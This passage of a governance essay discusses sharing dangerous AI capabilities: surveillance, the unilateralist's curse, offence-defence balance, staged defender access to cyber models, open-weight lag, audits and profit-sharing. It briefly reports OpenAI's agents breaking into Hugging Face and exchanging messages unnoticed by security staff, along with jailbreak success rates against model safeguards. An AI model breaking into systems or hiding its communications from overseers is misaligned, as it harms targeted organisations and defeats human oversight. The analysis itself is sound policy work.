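To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost 140 dollars per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP.

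Prevention would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried to make a weapon of which a single copy could cause a catastrophe, and the police had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each person, there would still be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

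Bostrom argues for preparing early because a warning might come only hours or days before an attack, while the system would take years to build. A state could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He grants that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush people who live differently, and that a captured world government might never allow another experiment. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter complains that critics often misread Bostrom, since he calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain black balls, such as a virus with which one person could kill billions. The correction is fair, but a network of cameras works equally well for any purpose, and whoever ran it would have the kind of power that makes one group's rule hard to reverse.

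Surveillance might also create the people it was meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule and ideas radicalise a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo and the Columbine attackers came from democracies. Still, the effect would not have to be large to matter. If oppression raised the residual from 8,000 people to 24,000, the chance that at least one of them got past the same police would rise from 55 percent to 91 percent.

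Ćirković would rather have researchers map how technologies depend on one another, so that they can find the dangerous ones in advance. This sometimes works, as it did with mirror bacteria, but it can also fail badly. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A complete map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, so the mapmakers would have to keep parts of it secret, which is difficult for the reasons Bostrom gives.

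### Well-meaning people who act alone

Wide access can go wrong without anyone in the residual being involved. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that even purely altruistic people will take a harmful step too often if each can take it alone and relies on their own judgement.

In a hypothetical case, five laboratories have each worked out how to make a bird flu virus spread between people. Each must decide whether to publish, and all of them want what is best for the world. The true value of publishing is −1, on a scale where zero is neutral. Each laboratory estimates this value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory publishes about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 percent, and the others can't undo it.

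If the laboratories' errors were half as large, each would go wrong about 2 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of them published would drop to about 11 percent. This is one of the better arguments for intelligence enhancement, because better judgement would reduce the risk even if nobody's motives changed.

| Number of laboratories | Chance of publication | Chance with half the error |
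|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 58 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | 37 percent |
| 38 | more than 99 percent | 58 percent |

As the last row shows, if greater ability halves everyone's error but also lets 38 laboratories make the discovery instead of five, the risk returns to its original level. Ability may reduce error by less than that, since many of the biases Stanovich and West studied had little to do with ability.

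The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends that people in this position hold back from acting unilaterally. For instance, the laboratories could vote. If publication needed three votes out of five, the original error would lead to a wrong decision about 3 percent of the time. Giving each laboratory a veto would be safer in this case, but it would make wrongly blocking a good publication more likely. If publishing were truly worth +1, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one laboratory wrongly blocked it.

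*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support conformity, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. Many reformers and scientists did good by defying nearly everyone. The objection has force for ordinary disagreements, where a mistaken pioneer does limited damage. But humanity survived all its past mistakes, so history is a poor guide to acts that could cause human extinction.

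### Attack and defence

Whether one reckless or hostile holder can do lasting damage depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves, which military theorists call the offence-defence balance. One definition quoted in *Offense defense balance* (2025) divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes 3 billion dollars of tanks to overcome 1 billion dollars of fortifications, the ratio is 3 and defenders are fairly secure. The theory predicts fiercer arms races and more wars as the ratio falls. It also matters whether others can tell attacking forces from defending ones, which they can't do with an AI system that searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders use it in the same way.

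Greater intelligence would strengthen both attackers and defenders, and which side benefits more may depend on how much intelligence increases. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, when the two sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment starts low and defenders benefit if it is already high.

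A simple example shows how this can happen with software. A program has 100 flaws. Attacker and defender each find a share x of them, independently, and the defender repairs the ones it finds before anyone can use them. The attacker is left with

100 × x × (1 − x)

usable flaws. If both sides find 10 percent, that is 9 flaws. If both find 50 percent, it is 25, so better tools have made things worse. At 99 percent it is about 1, and at 99.99 percent the attacker will almost certainly have nothing left. Giving everyone a very good tool for finding flaws could therefore end well, after a bad period in the middle. It depends on software makers not adding new flaws as fast as they remove old ones, and on users installing the repairs.

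Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is. A software company can run an attacker's search on its own program and send out a repair overnight, and people can often reverse damage by restoring files from a backup. Nobody can send a repair to the human immune system. Researchers have to design a vaccine, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and vaccinate people while the virus spreads. An outbreak that started with one case and doubled every 3 days would in theory reach 8.6 billion cases in 99 days, which is more than the world's population.

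If the same virus doubled only every 10 days, there would be about 1,000 cases after 100 days. Clean air and good masks could slow it before anyone identified it, and they would work against natural diseases too. So defence in biology is possible, but it relies more on equipment that people have in place beforehand than on discoveries. More intelligence may help defenders sooner in computer security than in biology.

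History offers little reassurance here. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* takes up a dispute in which the writer Tabarrok pointed out that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. The reply is that deaths do not measure the balance between offense and defense. That seems right, because few people have died in nuclear attacks since 1945 due to fear of retaliation, not any ability to stop the missiles.

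### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to shift the balance deliberately. In *d/acc*, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He sees the two aims as connected because free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, while people who struggle to defend themselves either fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who never leaves.

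Buterin explains the proposal by describing what goes wrong when each part is missing. People who spread powerful technology without caring about defence leave everyone exposed to catastrophe. Those who want defence under central control forget that the central authority may be the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which government-funded research may have caused (this is unsettled), and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne. People who only want to slow technology down will fall behind anyone who cheats.

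His example of success is a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in a breath, most buildings filter their air, and 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies away within two months, without anyone having to find the person who released the virus or trust a government to do so. The numbers are plausible. If filtering cut the number of people each case infects from five to two, and 60 percent of infected people then infected nobody, each case would lead to 0.8 new ones on average and the outbreak would shrink.

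*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that peace comes from statecraft. A missile shield can make war more likely, as critics of Reagan's programme feared. The essay accepts that defensive acceleration is more promising in biotechnology. For example, installing air filters in one country does not make it easier to attack a neighbouring one.

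A bigger problem is that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before most of these defences exist. Buterin found this criticism of his earlier writing especially persuasive. His first answer is to make people who use, supply or build harmful AI legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. Liability encourages companies to be careful, but it can't deter somebody who expects to die in the attack.

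If stronger measures were needed, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed a weekly permission. Each permission would cover every such chip or none. Any one of the three bodies could therefore halt the whole industry, which is a great deal of central control for a decentralised plan. This scheme is still much narrower than the Panopticon, since nobody has to watch what people do at home.

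### No irreparable harm by a single holder

No screening test or moral enhancement could reduce the chance of misuse to one in 20 billion for each of a billion people, and policing with 99.99 percent reliability would not be enough either. Better judgement reduces honest mistakes, but a larger number of actors can cancel the improvement. When very many people have access, somebody will eventually do the wrong thing, but it is still possible to limit how much damage that person does.

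Wide access therefore requires that no single holder can cause an existential catastrophe, whether by malice, accident or sincere misjudgement. A holder might still be able to do something terrible, as anyone with a lorry can now, but the rest of society would survive it. They could then punish the offender and change the rules, which is the kind of response TsviBT's majority handles best.

Good defences are one way to meet the condition, and keeping some essential ingredient out of individuals' hands is another. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine for it. A million people could then use AI to study viruses, but none of them could produce one without a company's help.

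Dangerous steps can also be made to require two people. Suppose a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of wanting a catastrophe. If each can act alone, the yearly chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If they are split into 500,000 pairs and both partners must agree, the chance falls to about one in 2 million. The holders must not choose their own partners, because people with the same terrible aim look for one another, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did.

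Nobody can take back or divide up a person's intelligence, so the limits for amplified people have to be on laboratories and materials. An open-weight model cannot be taken back either. Its developer would have to be confident that it met the condition at release and would still meet it when combined with whatever its users could later obtain. A model that is harmless while a few companies make all synthetic DNA may stop being harmless when a cheap machine can make it in a garage.

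## Staged access, outside checks and shared benefits

A company that has built a dangerous model has options besides keeping it to itself or giving it to everybody. It can admit a few users at a time, let outsiders check its work, or keep the model and share the money. Companies and governments tried some of these arrangements in 2026, mostly with AI systems that find flaws in software, so there is now some evidence about where they fail.

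### Defenders first

In defender-first access, a developer gives a dual-use capability to defenders, such as browser makers, before anyone else. If a browser maker uses it to find and fix a flaw, an attacker who gets the same tool six months later has one fewer flaw to exploit. The capability will still spread eventually, but the developer only has to delay that, which is easier than keeping it secret forever. The plan fails if defenders don't finish their repairs before attackers get the capability.

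The largest trial of staged access so far is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible because one repair to shared software protects everybody who installs it. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands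 of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It had admitted about 200, or at most about one in a thousand. A small hospital outside the programme has to wait for its suppliers to repair the software it uses.

OpenAI restricted only part of a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), most users of GPT-6 Astra would get a version that refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get the full abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers in OpenAI's programme for defenders. The announcement gave no criteria for choosing the testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they included the United States government and others responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

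One reason to keep the names secret is that thieves could use a list of testers to choose targets. But without names or criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI chose well. An independent auditor could check the list in confidence.

In both programmes the developer decides who gets access and also has a commercial interest. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The customers who pay most may not be those whose protection would help the most people. Governments can also overrule the developer. Anthropic reports that the United States issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

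Developers vet people because filtering requests is not enough. A bank's security team and a thief may both ask a model to find a way into the same bank. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attackers also get through. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so the chance of obtaining usable help should be lower.

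### What the defenders repaired

The large companies in Glasswing found many software flaws and fixed a large share of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

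Microsoft, another partner, had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday credits AI tools in general, and nobody has worked out how many of these fixes Microsoft would have shipped without early access to Mythos Preview.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on it, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic searched this software itself, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives these totals for 2 November:

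| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of the reported flaws and fewer than 2 percent of all candidates. Many users may not have installed those repairs.

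*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure. It counts 217 repairs in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. That list covers 7,349 findings, while the dashboard counts every repair Anthropic knows about, which may explain much of the difference. Neither figure suggests that open-source maintainers are keeping up.

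A shortage of labour looks like the best explanation for the small number of repairs. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also gave two other explanations. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some repair flaws without announcing it. But by November the 90 days had long passed for the earliest reports.

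Poor reports make the shortage worse. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but the scanning service leaves more of that checking to the maintainers. One project is a small sample, but it shows how a company can look productive by shifting work to volunteers.

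Repair matters as much as discovery in the model of software flaws used earlier, where attacker and defender each find a share x of 100 flaws. If the defender repairs only a share r of those it finds, the attacker is left with

100 × x × (1 − r × x)

usable flaws. If both sides find 90 percent and the defender repairs everything it finds, 9 remain. If the defender repairs only 12 percent of what it finds, about 80 remain. A better search tool then helps the attacker far more than the defender, even though the defender had it first.

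VulnCheck also says that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. The number is hard to interpret because attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the United States government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The number would also be low if the defenders' head start had worked, because they would have repaired the flaws before anyone used them.

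The evidence shows that a developer should spend money on helping open-source projects test and release repairs. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on sale, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. Until open-source projects get this help, attackers have a reason to steal any long list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws.

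### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get a comparable tool. They might steal the restricted model or get round the safeguards of a rival company's model. The release of an open-weight model of similar ability would also end the head start, and is the easiest of these events for outsiders to measure.

| Measurement | Ability compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
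| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many AI tests into one index. It is an average for all-round ability since January 2026, so the two cyber figures are a better guide to Glasswing.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of about 4 months. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from the previous November, a lag of about 7 months. AISI gives the short tasks more weight because there are more of them. For most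 of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about 46 dollars with the open model GLM-5.2 and about 85 dollars with the closed models it matched. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had been an unusually large advance.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived. Their example, GLM-5.3, came out in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

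GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic also competes with the company that makes GLM-5.3, so it might be quick to see danger in it. But a model that can build a working attack on its own is dangerous to anyone whose software has an unrepaired flaw, even if better models exist.

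Progress among open models is also uneven. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another Chinese model well below the most recent leaders. Planners should therefore expect a lead of roughly four to seven months, and shouldn't rely on the upper end.

That is very little time for repairing software. Suppose the lead is 120 days, a defender finds a flaw on day 30, and the maintainer takes the full 90 days to repair it. The repair comes out on the day the lead ends, when nobody has installed it yet.

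Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive them in an update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use this interval to produce working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. For a flaw like this, the head start can end before the repair reaches any users. Software makers can reduce the danger by delivering repairs as soon as they publish them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has decided to release updates more often because it has seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently.

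Restricting models can also leave some defenders worse off than open access would. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Both points are fair. Open models help a skilled company under attack, but an organisation that takes months to install a security fix may only become an easier target.

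Defender-first access would be harder to use against engineered viruses. Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals, and then people had to receive them. A lead of four to seven months might be enough to design a vaccine, but not to protect people with it. Where protection takes years to build, the developer would have to restrict the dangerous ability for years too, and open-weight developers would have to cooperate.

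### Evaluators, an accord and a law

Staged access leaves the developer in charge of its own model. An outsider could check whether the developer chooses users carefully, tests its systems properly and keeps its agents under control.

One proposal is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

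An evaluator who works in the building can notice things a visitor would miss. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face and had six days there. Someone present in May might have heard that agents were exchanging messages and asked whether the people responsible for security knew.

How much embedded evaluators can achieve depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who sees only finished models cannot detect trouble during training. One who needs the company's permission to publish can warn its managers but nobody else. A company that can end the arrangement at any time may do so just when the evaluator finds something serious. Embedding evaluators lets outsiders inspect a system, but does not by itself let them stop it or replace the people who run it.

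The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also a voluntary promise, and no court can enforce it. President Trump, who called it morally binding, signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

Promises still have some value because a public commitment gives employees and journalists a standard to hold the company to. Companies may also keep a commitment more readily if their rivals have made the same one. But they are under the most pressure to break it when keeping it would put them at a serious disadvantage. A company that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might not wait for an auditor just to avoid embarrassment.

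Illinois's SB 315 differs from a voluntary promise because it is a law on audits, so a company that ignores it faces whatever penalties the law provides. The size of those penalties matters. If an audit would delay a release by three months and cost the company a billion dollars in sales, a fine of one million dollars would not persuade it to comply, but an order to keep the model off the market might.

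How well an audit law works also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. If companies can choose their own, an auditing firm that finds many faults may lose customers to one that finds few. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to every company. Auditors would also need access to unreleased models, such as the one most responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

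All these checks work best on companies that keep control of their models. According to The Next Web, a separate White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers some closed models but reportedly no open ones so far. Governments can still test an open-weight model after release, as an American government centre did with GLM-5.3, but by then they can only use a bad result to warn defenders. Checks on a powerful open-weight model have to happen before release and include the power to forbid that release.

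### Sharing the income

Some proposals would leave one company holding the capability but give everyone part of what it earns. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues propose one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only a transformative advance in AI could have produced them. The promise costs little now because any given company is unlikely to earn such profits. It could be a contract, so that a court could enforce it.

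Suppose a clause required a company to pay nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on anything above that. If world output were 100 trillion dollars and the company earned 2 trillion, it would owe 9 billion on the middle band and 200 billion on the rest. The total of 209 billion dollars would be about 26 dollars for each person on Earth. A larger windfall or a higher rate would give people more, but 2 trillion dollars is far more than any company has earned in a year.

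The company would decide how to build and use its system, and the clause would set only what it owed afterwards. The company could reduce the payment by reporting less profit, for example by spending its income on more data centres. It could also refuse to pay if it became too powerful for a court to control. Bostrom's common good principle has the same weakness.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes sharing ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom also wants better corporate governance and safeguards to stop a host government from seizing foreign investors' holdings. He considers the model very imperfect, but more practical than a new international body if AGI is coming soon, because companies, shares and the laws that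 govern them already exist.

Foreign investors would gain if the project went well, which might make their governments less eager to sabotage it. But buying a share takes savings, so a girl in an Azerbaijani village would gain little unless her government or a charity invested for her. In a crisis, the host government might also decide that national security mattered more than its promise to investors.

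### Why income does not bring control

Open investment can spread control of a company a little, because shareholders usually have votes, but companies can separate control from money. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and investors from every country own the other 90 percent in shares with one vote each. The investors receive 90 percent of the dividends, but the founder has about 53 percent of the votes (100 for every 90 of theirs) and can win any ordinary vote alone.

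Equal votes would help, but millions of small shareholders rarely act together. They vote perhaps once a year, on directors and major business decisions. They don't see what the company's AI agents are doing at a given moment, and they have no direct way to stop them.

People who receive income without votes have even less influence. A payment from a windfall clause could help them pay for their own AI advisers or lawyers, but it gives them no right to inspect the company. They might also become less willing to object, since stopping the system would stop their payments. A government that depended on the money for schools and hospitals would have the same problem.

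Sharing the income from a capability is still worthwhile, and it can be much safer than sharing the capability itself, because a share of the income doesn't give people the ability to make a virus. But it has to come with separate powers to inspect, stop and replace whoever holds the capability.

### An international project

States could share those powers directly by building advanced AI together. Proposals often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), in which a single international institution would develop the most advanced AI and its members would prohibit that work everywhere else. Member states would decide what to build, inspect it and distribute the benefits.

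Whether control is shared depends on the voting rules. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave members votes according to their investment. The American member began with about 61 percent, so nothing could pass without it. A state with the most chips and researchers would probably ask for similar terms and might refuse to join without them. If every large member could instead veto new uses, no single state could misuse the system, but any of them could block work on a vaccine to win a concession elsewhere.

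States have failed to agree on something similar before. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. The country that is ahead in AI today would likewise have a reason to delay giving up its lead, and its rivals would have a reason not to trust it.

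An international project also shares some weaknesses with sole control. Thieves would have one main target, and spies could get in as employees of its members. If the project succeeded, it could become a singleton, with no rival to correct its mistakes. It would improve on control by a single government only if members could, in practice, stop the work and remove its leaders, even when those leaders came from the most powerful member.

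### How the arrangements compare

Access rules, audits and payments cannot make a disobedient system obey, but some arrangements give people more time and more chances to notice the problem. The table below covers arrangements for a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above. Several of the arrangements could be used together.

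| Arrangement | Can the holder direct the capability? | Will it be used for protection? | Can others stop the holder? | Can misuse by one party be contained? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | Only if the system reliably obeys | Depends on one holder's aims and judgement | Only if they had the power beforehand | Yes, unless the holder or a thief misuses it | Whoever the holder chooses |
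| Open access | Only if every copy obeys, and nobody can correct them all | By many users, but some will attack | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Only if no single user can do irreparable harm | Anyone able to run it, and people they help |
| Defenders first | Only if the system obeys, but early users may find faults | Yes at first, if repairs keep up with discoveries | The developer can stop users, but users cannot stop the developer | Mostly, until similar models spread | The developer, its chosen users and people who rely on them |
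| Evaluators and audits | More likely, if a bad result delays use | They can check this but not ensure it | Only if the law lets them forbid or halt use | Better for closed models than for open ones | The public, through fewer accidents |
| Windfall clause | No effect | No effect | No | No effect | Whoever receives the payments |
| Open global investment | Only if the system obeys | Depends on the company and its regulator | Partly, through regulators and shareholders with enough votes | As well as the company's security allows | Mostly people with money to invest |
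| International project | Only if the system obeys, with more time to test if rivals stop | If members agree on its use | Yes, if no member can overrule the rest | Yes inside the project, if its security holds and states prevent rival projects | Member states, and others if the treaty includes them |
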